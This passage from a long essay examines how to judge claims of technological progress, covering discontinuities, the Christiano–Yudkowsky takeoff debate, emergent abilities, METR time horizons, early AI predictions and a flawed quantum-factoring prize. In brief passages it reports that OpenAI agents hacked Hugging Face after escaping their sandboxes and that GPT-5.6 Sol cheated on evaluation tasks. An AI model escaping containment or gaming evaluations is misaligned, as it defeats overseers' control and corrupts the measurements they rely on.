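A second comparison would test LeCun's explanation against the mundane ones, poor robot hands and scarce training data. Researchers could have an LLM-based system and one of LeCun's design control identical robots, with the same amount of robot training data, and give them chores that neither had practised. If only LeCun's system could do the chores, poor hands and scarce data could not explain the difference. If both failed, the robots themselves would be a likely cause. If the LLM-based system could work for a month in homes it had never seen, about as reliably as a person, the claim that LLMs are a dead end for the physical world would be very hard to defend.

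The test is easier to run for vision. Doctors and engineers also have to count and locate things in images. A model's mistakes with mugs and neon signs are a useful warning if they predict its mistakes with X-rays and circuit diagrams. Otherwise, they have little practical importance.

### What follows from an easy failure

A failure on an easy task refutes any claim that the system can reliably do everything people can. It is also a good reason not to use the system unsupervised for work that depends on the same skill. For example, a hospital should care that a model sometimes miscounts objects in a picture, even if the model has also proved a theorem.

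The failure is much weaker evidence about tasks that use other skills, however advanced those seem to us. Before treating it as evidence against a harder ability, a critic should be able to name the component that both tasks share. The critic should also check that the test let the system use the abilities it had, since GPT-5.6 Sol's low score came largely from how the test handled its memory. Even a real failure is a poor guide to the next few years, given how much ARC-AGI-2 scores changed between 2025 and 2026.

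The lack of cat-level AI also doesn't make it premature to work on controlling AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun told *Fortune* he had no concerns about such incidents. He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. He may be right about the cause, but the agents got out without a cat's understanding of the physical world, so anyone who had waited for cat-level AI before building better sandboxes would have started too late.

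## How often abilities have arrived in jumps

Someone who asks to see the number 21 factored, or a robot as capable as a cat, assumes that a large success usually follows smaller ones. The history of technology mostly supports this, but it also includes some very large jumps. Smaller steps did come before several of these jumps, but on a measure that few people were watching.

### Measuring a jump in years

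AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, spent several years looking for abrupt advances in the past. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends, from the height of the tallest building to the price of books. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and calculated how many years ahead of it the record was. They called an advance a *discontinuity* if it was at least ten years ahead.

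Explosives are the most extreme case. Over about a thousand years, they went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. If the earlier progress was linear, explosives gained 1.5 times the power of TNT in a thousand years, and the jump to nuclear weapons equaled about 3 million years of progress. If it was exponential, their power doubled twice in a thousand years, and the jump took about 11 more doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress.

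The bomb was a jump on either assumption, but whether other cases count as jumps depends on the curve fitted to past progress. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. The researchers also compared it with warships, whose sizes had been growing along an even steeper curve. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

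Grace reports ten events that were clearly equal to more than a century of earlier progress and five that were clearly equal to between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best guess at the earlier trend, but that trend was so unclear that this may not mean much. Only 1.4% of new data points were clear jumps of more than a century, but those jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in the trends.

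The study included two AI trends, and neither had a substantial jump. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that started a period of rapid progress in image recognition, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. Two trends are too few to show that AI progress is unusually smooth.

### How common are jumps in a fairer sample?

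About 32% of the trends had at least one clear jump of more than a century. The researchers chose trends in which they suspected a jump, and they had offered a bounty for suggestions, so the share among all technologies could be different. Grace says the figure could at best set an upper limit on that share.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read up on each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of them big, which is 24% of the list. He then guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 out of 50, or 8%.

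Earlier work by AI Impacts provides a small check on that guess. It had already examined eight of his technologies. He thought seven of them had plausibly made a big jump, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those. If the same proportion of his 12 big cases held up, the estimate would be about 10%.

Sempere's method has its own weaknesses. He relied on his own judgment, and he worried that his interest in jumps would make him see too many. Some of his categories, such as robotics, are so broad that they contain dozens of trends, any of which might have jumped. Still, about 10% is a better starting point than 32% for a technology that nobody selected for its dramatic progress. He estimated that a technology that makes a large jump at some point has about a 1% chance of making it in any given year. Since only about one technology in ten makes such a jump, the yearly chance for a randomly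 chosen technology is roughly 0.1%. For AI, he guessed a 30% chance of a large jump at some point, but admitted that he had no principled way to arrive at that number.

So a claim that a technology will leap ahead next year should start with a low probability, unless the claimant can explain why this case is different. The best examples of such explanations come from the North Atlantic.

### Crossing the Atlantic in 1919 and 1957

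Until 1919 the fastest way to cross the Atlantic was by ship. Liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years, and in 1909 the fastest averaged about 30 miles an hour. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber. They took about 16 hours and travelled roughly four times as fast as the best liner.

Aircraft had taken sixteen years to become four times as fast, starting from the Wrights' machine of 1903, which could reach about 30 miles an hour. Range had grown much more, from 852 feet in 1903 to 24 miles in 1905 and, by 1919, to the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the ocean. Until then, faster planes made no difference to the crossing record, because none could fly far enough to make the crossing. Grace calculates that if the 1903 machine had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count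 as a discontinuity.

Range was a component measure, and a plane could cross the Atlantic only once its range reached about 1,600 miles. A sceptic in 1918 who asked for a plane that could cross slightly faster than a ship would have been asking for a milestone that no plane ever passed. A flight of 800 miles, and then one of 1,200, would have been more useful milestones to ask for.

The intercontinental missile was even easier to foresee. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown ball, so it can only go far if it goes fast. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile travels furthest when launched at 45 degrees, and its speed over the ground is then

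ground speed = √(*g* × range ÷ 2)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second per second. A range of 200 miles, about that of Germany's V-2 rocket in 1944, requires about 2,800 miles an hour. A range of 1,600 miles requires about 8,000. No missile could have crossed the Atlantic at a speed only slightly higher than a plane's.

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, the R-7, in August 1957. The shortest time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. As Grace points out, someone watching rockets improve faster than planes could have predicted that the record would jump as soon as rockets had the range. Past delivery times alone showed no sign of the jump.

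A jump on one measure may be no progress on another. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week to cross. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

The other jumps on the list had various causes. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. Grace suspects that people could have built something like it earlier but had no reason to, since it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The jump in superconductors came with only a year's warning. Physicists thought that theory ruled out superconduction at temperatures more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 they were surprised to find a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and the next year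 a related one did so at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

A smooth curve on some other measure doesn't help people who never see it. One reader of Sempere's survey objected that calling progress gradual means very little if specialists can always find such a curve afterwards. He asked whether progress in large ships had been gradual from the point of view of Tokugawa Japan. Someone judging a claim from outside therefore needs a precursor that somebody was measuring at the time and was willing to report.

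Jumps also tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds up, a surprising result is a reason to expect more soon.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have debated for years whether powerful AI will arrive in a jump. In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI system that can do something very valuable, somebody will usually have built one that does it slightly worse. He expected that the worse version would also be valuable, so people would sell it, use it and spend money improving it. The world would then already have changed a lot by the time the better version arrived.

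Christiano forecast that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Output has been growing by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, whereas doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. He called this a slow takeoff, but he expected AI to have large effects sooner than people who imagine a sudden jump do, because weaker versions would already be in use.

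Yudkowsky thinks that for some important abilities, a slightly worse version achieves almost nothing. His main example is human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, but humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees have developed none of the technology needed to get there. He also cites nuclear chain reactions, which die out if they are just below the threshold. He thinks an AI system's ability to improve AI, or to reason well enough to invent new technology, might cross a similar threshold. He doubts that companies and investors can see such thresholds coming early enough to develop the intermediate steps.

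Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to build rockets. If it had been, much better toolmakers would have appeared long before humans did. AI companies are trying very hard to make useful systems, so he expects them to find the intermediate versions. This is the strongest part of his case, and it fits the Paris Gun, where nobody had been trying to reach high altitudes. It is weaker against the 1919 flight, because many people wanted to cross the ocean by air, but a plane with three quarters of the necessary range could not do it.

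Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about whether the weaker versions of a dangerous AI system will be worth much. If AI could suddenly do work that companies had long been trying to automate, and no weaker product had come first, that would count against Christiano's view. If AI caused economic output to double in four years, that would count heavily against Yudkowsky's, because he expected AI to become dangerous before it had changed the economy that much. He has also said his view makes few predictions about the years before AI becomes dangerous, which makes it hard to test in advance.

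Christiano and Yudkowsky did disagree about one near-term prediction, whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. In 2021 Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. This gives a likelihood ratio of at least 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, enough to move an undecided reader from 50% to about 67% confidence in his view. A Google DeepMind system had missed gold by one point the year before. AI therefore progressed faster than Christiano expected, but a slightly worse system still came first, as he had argued it should.

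By late 2026 Christiano had become much more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine describes that timeline as an outlier even among people who worry about such disasters. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Christiano also thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

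He has not conceded the argument, because his view never required progress to be slow. Weaker versions of an automated AI researcher exist, and companies value them highly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026.

Christiano's forecast about the economy looks less likely to prove correct. At 3% a year, world output grows by about 13% in four years, far short of doubling. If AI becomes superhuman in 2027 and the economy then doubles within a year, no four-year doubling will have come first. In that case, he would have been right that weaker versions come first but wrong about how much time everyone else would have to react.

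### Emergent abilities

A similar dispute began in 2022 over language models, when Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described what they called emergent abilities. They defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems, but the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

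In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. An arithmetic test that accepts only perfect answers gives no credit to a model that gets most of the digits right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, the models' arithmetic improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one of which required an exact match. They could make older image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by using a strict enough scoring rule.

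Suppose an answer takes ten steps, each step is equally likely to be right, and mistakes are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is then the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | Score with partial credit | Score if all ten steps must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% |

Late improvements in per-step accuracy raise the all-or-nothing score far more than earlier ones. Going from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 11 percentage points to the score, while the smaller gain from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 55.

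Something like this may explain a recent result with the video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty. A player has to survive a long series of fights, and losing one ends the run. In a run of twenty fights, raising a model's chance of surviving each fight from 90% to 99.5% would raise its chance of winning the run from 12% to 90%.

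Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that emergent abilities often have a precursor in the accuracy of the separate steps, which critics and developers can find by giving partial credit. But calling these abilities a mirage goes too far. The all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice, since a payroll program that gets one step in ten wrong still pays staff the wrong amount.

Later work suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes by how well they predicted text. Models that predicted equally well tended to do equally well on other tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their predictions reached a certain quality, and then began to improve, even under smoother scoring rules. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training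 on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict when it would appear in ordinary models. In some cases the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power as the small ones.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, describes the same pattern on a larger scale. It gives the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better, for each generation of OpenAI's models, measured mostly on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI started solving open mathematical problems one after another when it began using a model that scored about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next word or symbol rose from 40% at 0.91 to 47% at 0.76.

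Pachocki writes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Yudkowsky responded, as Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". The evidence favours Yudkowsky on this point. A component measure that changes smoothly doesn't help anyone name the next milestone unless they also have a theory connecting the measure to the milestone, as Fermi's team had for uranium.

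Perplexity also misses a lot of progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on it, although they came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length.

### Have recent models been on trend?

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI works on it. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer.

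Horizons doubled about every seven months until 2024 and have doubled about every four months since. GPT-5 (August 2025) had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had one of about 12 hours. On the older trend, the horizon would have grown to about 4 hours in those six months, or 6.5 hours on the newer one. So Opus 4.6 was almost a year ahead of the older trend and nearly four months ahead of the newer one, although the estimates are uncertain.

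By AI Impacts' standard, this is far from a discontinuity, but that standard is a poor fit for something that improves this quickly. Ten years at one doubling every seven months is 17 doublings, so a model ten years ahead of Opus 4.6 would have to do tasks that take a person more than 800 years of full-time work. AI could therefore change the world without ever producing such a discontinuity.

Since then, models have become too capable for the test to measure reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In June, METR couldn't settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it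 counted cheating as success. These estimates are too far apart to show whether the model was on trend.

A subtler problem is that short time horizons can make steady progress look like a jump. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. For AI, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks turned out to be almost equally hard, so a model that improves at a steady pace will move through that range quickly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

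The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the calculation treats human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its time horizon plot, with much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. This shows a real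 weakness, but the scoring was all-or-nothing. If the staff had graded how close each design came to being useful, they would have a better idea of whether the first useful one is months or years away.

Models handle shorter tasks in real work at AI companies than on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on the wrong charts, and that the length of real tasks models complete 80% of the time is also growing much more slowly than forecast.

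OpenAI's figures support the first half of this better than the second. From March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by about 10 percentage points, so the 23-point gain on the shorter tasks is equivalent to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months. That is one every three to four months, close to the benchmark's pace. The comparison is rough because the mix of tasks may have changed. But it suggests that the tasks agents can complete are much shorter in real work than on the benchmark, while their length is growing at a similar rate, at least around 50% success.

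The other widely used trend is the research group Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale and so smooths out the oddities of any one test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. By 23 October 2026 Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166, which Mantell and Stewart describe as a tie with Fable 5.1, so the scores can shift by a point or two. In November Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks taken from Epoch's own work.

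The leading public models from three companies are within a few points of one another. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, so none of these models is far ahead of the others.

The clearest departure from trend is inside Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there in 2026 and found that, since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on its own version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up, as of October 2026, to AI helping with the research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam adds that Anthropic was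 partly catching up with its rivals, and that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the gain.

If METR is right, AI must have sped up researchers' labour by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so to double the overall pace, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing power stays fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelve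 times, which is consistent with this estimate, though people are not very good at judging their own productivity.

In Cotra's naive extrapolation, the speed-up reinforces itself and leads to superintelligence within a year. Progress would be continuous, with each model slightly better than the last, but new models would come so fast that outsiders might see only a few of them.

The data fit more than one account of what happened at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could show a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding the unreleased models makes a steeper slope more likely. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. This would match the pattern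 Grace noticed in older technologies, where jumps and changes of pace tend to come together.

Models released over the next year should show which of these accounts is right. Anthropic's index rises by about 29 points a year on the current slope and would rise by about 15 on the old one. If Mythos was only a single step, the models of late 2027 should score about 14 points lower than the current slope predicts. By Naam's rule, that gap is nearly three doublings of the time horizon, which is large enough to see even with noisy scores if Anthropic publishes them.

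## Why reaching a step may prove little

An earlier step that everyone can see may still be weak evidence for the larger claim. The step may be real but not lead to the goal. Or it may be a false pass, where the claimant passed the test without having the ability it was meant to measure. Better testing can expose a false pass, but it cannot show whether a real step leads to the goal.

### Simon's four predictions

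In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

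Simon could point to real results. He, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. A Los Alamos program had beaten a weak player on a six-by-six chessboard in 1956, and an IBM computer had played two passable amateur games on a full board a year later. In 1958 Simon and his colleagues wrote that only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed.

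In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus describes a recurring pattern of dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulties. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice took 35 moves to beat the chess program that Simon had helped to write. A geometry program by Herbert Gelernter found a neat proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. One leading authority praised it as a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced the same proof to Pappus, around AD 300. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but by 1963 they were not doing so.

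By 1954 a computer could translate by looking up words in a dictionary and replacing them one by one. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million trying to turn this into proper translation, without success. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had solved many problems quickly and so felt that a working system was close. But those were the simplest problems, he said, and the few that remained were very hard.

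Bar-Hillel called this kind of mistake the *first step fallacy*. People commit it when they treat an early success as progress towards a distant goal without reason to think that more of the same will get them there. Dreyfus later compared it to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on. A climber gains height whether or not hills reach the sky, just as a computer with a dictionary would have got single words right whether or not the method could handle whole sentences. The computer's early success therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

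### Papert's reply

Bar-Hillel argued only that early success does not show that the goal is near. Dreyfus went further and took the difficulties as a sign that the field was close to a permanent boundary. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them, and that the others needed human abilities such as tolerating ambiguity and telling the essential from the accidental. He wrote that significant progress in those other areas would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, for which the only prototype was the brain.

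Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, argues in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus's whole theory rested on the claim that AI had stagnated, and that Dreyfus had never said how he measured progress. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest papers.

Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, and it beat him soundly. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing chess programs as they were in 1965, not making a prediction. Papert replied that if Greenblatt's program was a significant development, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary of what computers could do had already failed once. If it was not, Papert argued, the boundary might lie beyond the level of most human players, and researchers could achieve a great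 deal without crossing it.

Papert also gave more ordinary reasons for the slow progress: the early programs were full of bugs, the computers were tiny, and few people were doing the work. Dreyfus had made fun of a robot that took minutes to pick up a block. Papert replied that its builders had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easy to program, and that they had cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's article was in press.

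Dreyfus put chess and draughts (checkers) in different areas of intelligence because a computer could search draughts well enough but not chess. Papert's rough figures were 30 legal moves in an average chess position and 7 in draughts. A program that looks six moves ahead has to consider about 729 million sequences in chess and 118,000 in draughts. The difference is large, a factor of about 6,200, but a faster computer can make up for it.

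If small successes on weak machines are poor evidence that a goal is near, then small failures on them are also poor evidence that it is out of reach. Dreyfus saw the problem with arguing from such successes, but he relied heavily on such failures in his own argument.

Another of Papert's complaints applies to anyone who discounts a step after somebody has reached it. A critic can say a chess program is not intelligent because people programmed it. If the program learns, the critic can say it learned under special conditions, and so on, always "demanding one more line of proof". A critic who names the milestone beforehand will find this harder to do.

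### What later progress settled

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It relied mainly on searching enormous numbers of positions, as several of the 1950s programs had. So in chess the early steps did lead to the goal, but Simon misjudged how far away it was. A computer proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, 29 years late. People can argue about whether that theorem was important enough to fulfill Simon's second prediction, but nobody doubts the importance of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, 59 years after the deadline.

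The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described two rival schools of early AI. One used logic to manipulate symbols, while the other tried to imitate networks of neurons and relied on learning and statistics. The neural networks that now translate well and recognise images come from the second school. People who had extrapolated from the dictionaries of 1954 were right that computers would translate, but the method that worked did not develop from those dictionaries, which is the kind of case Bar-Hillel was warning about.

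It counts against Dreyfus's own prediction, though, because those networks run on digital computers, and in 1965 he ruled out the machine as well as the method of programming it. He could still say that a network trained on examples is closer to what he had in mind than a list of rules is.

Simon was right that computers would eventually do these things, but a program that proved 38 elementary theorems gave him hardly any grounds for saying "within ten years". Dreyfus's record also doesn't refute everyone who now says that current AI is taking the wrong approach. LeCun, for example, names a specific component that he thinks language models lack, and people can test whether he is right.

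Exams are a more recent example of this problem. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post written when GPT-4 was a leading model, points out that GPT-4 could pass the bar exam although it lacked memory and could not reliably stick to known facts, both of which a lawyer needs. The exam is a reasonable test for people because someone who can pass it usually has these other abilities too, but this was not true of GPT-4.

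The post recommends milestones based on real work instead, but these can fail to show progress. Suppose we measure what share of the open requests for improvements to public software an AI system can handle. As soon as a system can handle a request, somebody will use it to do so, and the request will no longer be open. So the share would stay close to zero however good AI became.

### The QDay Prize

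The programs in the cases above did what their authors said they did, but in April 2026 a prize went to a result that was not what it seemed.

Project Eleven sells tools for switching to encryption that quantum computers should not be able to break. It offered one bitcoin, then worth about $77,000, to whoever solved the biggest elliptic-curve cryptography problem by running Shor's algorithm on an existing quantum computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, and a large enough quantum computer could break it in much the same way as RSA.

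The organisers of the QDay Prize invited Gidney to take part in May 2025, but he thought it was a terrible idea and declined. He gives two reasons in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* (Gidney, 2026). Existing machines make about one error per thousand gates, while breaking a real key takes billions of gates. Entrants would therefore have to do without error correction, and the resources such circuits need are completely different from the ones that matter.

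His other reason was that Shor's algorithm can easily solve small problems by accident. He had shown this in a 2025 April Fools' paper, which claimed to have factored every number up to 255 with a quantum computer, but the method worked just as quickly with a random number generator. The organisers knew about this paper and promised to reject any such trick. Gidney warned them that the winner would probably be whoever was best at hiding how much luck had helped.

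The prize went to Giancarlo Lelli, who had used an IBM quantum computer to recover a 15-bit key. Project Eleven called it a 512-fold jump over the previous public demonstration. The key was nine bits longer, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

The researcher Yuval Adam then replaced the quantum computer in Lelli's published code with /dev/urandom, Linux's standard source of random numbers, and left nearly everything else alone. According to Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator*, the program still recovered the key in a comparable number of attempts. Jonas Schnelli, a former maintainer of Bitcoin's main software, said he had reproduced the result in about 20 lines of Python.

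This works because an ordinary computer can quickly check whether a guessed private key, which is a secret number, matches the public key. Lelli's program turned each output of the quantum computer, called a *shot*, into a guess and tested it. A 15-bit key has only about 33,000 possible values, so with enough shots, one guess will probably be right even if they are all random.

| Random guesses | Chance of finding a 15-bit key |
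|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 95% |

A hundred thousand random guesses at a 256-bit Bitcoin key would have less than one chance in 10^71 of success, so luck helps only with keys too short for practical use. Lelli acknowledged in the notes that random noise would probably find the key if there were many more shots than possible values.

For a 17-bit key in the same code, random numbers succeeded in two runs out of five, and the quantum computer succeeded in its only run. Some readers thought Adam had not done enough runs, and they were right that these results don't prove the two are equally good. But the results don't support Lelli's claim either, because something with a 40% chance of happening often happens on the first try.

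Gidney looked through the code and found that the quantum circuit seemed correct, though some design choices were odd. He thought this made the problem treacherous, because someone can build the right circuit, get the expected answer and celebrate without noticing that the answer came from somewhere else. He also pointed out that the entry would have given the same result in 1996, when quantum gates failed about 10% of the time instead of about 0.1%. The test therefore cannot measure that improvement.

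One of the organisers replied that three independent physicists had judged the entries against a fixed rubric and that the winner had followed the rules. Gidney answered that in that case the rules were wrong. Alex Pruden, who founded Project Eleven, called the result incremental progress and complained that critics were changing the requirements after the fact. That complaint is sometimes fair, as Papert's was, but here the critics were asking only for what the organisers had promised in advance to require, a legitimate use of the quantum computer.

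By 26 April the organisers had accepted the criticism and were asking for other ideas. Gidney would like to see open tests of this kind, but he had no ideas for the near term. He worried that the prize had done the opposite of what it was meant to do. There are good reasons to prepare for quantum attacks, and the prize had given another joke to people who would rather not prepare.

### A home computer, an abacus and a dog

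In the humorous paper *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) set out to match every quantum factoring record with a VIC-20, a home computer from 1981, and then with an abacus and a dog. The dog, Scribble, rarely barks, so his owner played ball with him until he did. His three barks gave a factor of both 15 and 21. He then barked five times, giving a factor of 35, which a quantum experiment had failed to factor in 2019.

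The most impressive record on their list was a 2024 claim that researchers had factored 2,048-bit numbers, as long as real RSA keys, on a machine made by the company D-Wave. In each of these numbers, the two prime factors were only 2 or 6 apart. That makes them very easy to find. If *x* is the number halfway between the factors and *d* is its distance from each, then

*N* = (*x* − *d*)(*x* + *d*) = *x*² − *d*²

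For example, 55 is the product of 5 and 11, which are 6 apart, so *d* is 3. Adding 3² to 55 gives 64, which is 8², and the factors are 8 − 3 and 8 + 3. For the 2,048-bit numbers, one only has to take a square root and check whether *d* is 1 or 3. Gutmann and Neuhaus wrote a program for this and ran it on a simulation of the VIC-20's processor. It factored all ten numbers, and a real VIC-20 would need about 16.5 seconds for each. Nobody would come across such a number in practice, because programs that generate RSA keys normally make sure that the two primes are far apart.

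Other records relied on knowing the answer in advance. In 2013 John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alex Vargo showed that someone who already knows the factors can simplify Shor's algorithm until two qubits are enough to factor any product of two different odd primes. They demonstrated this on a number with 20,000 digits.

The paper is mostly a long joke, but it ends with serious rules for a factoring test:

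- Somebody who is not involved picks two random primes of 64 or 128 bits that are far apart, multiplies them, hands over the product and throws the primes away.
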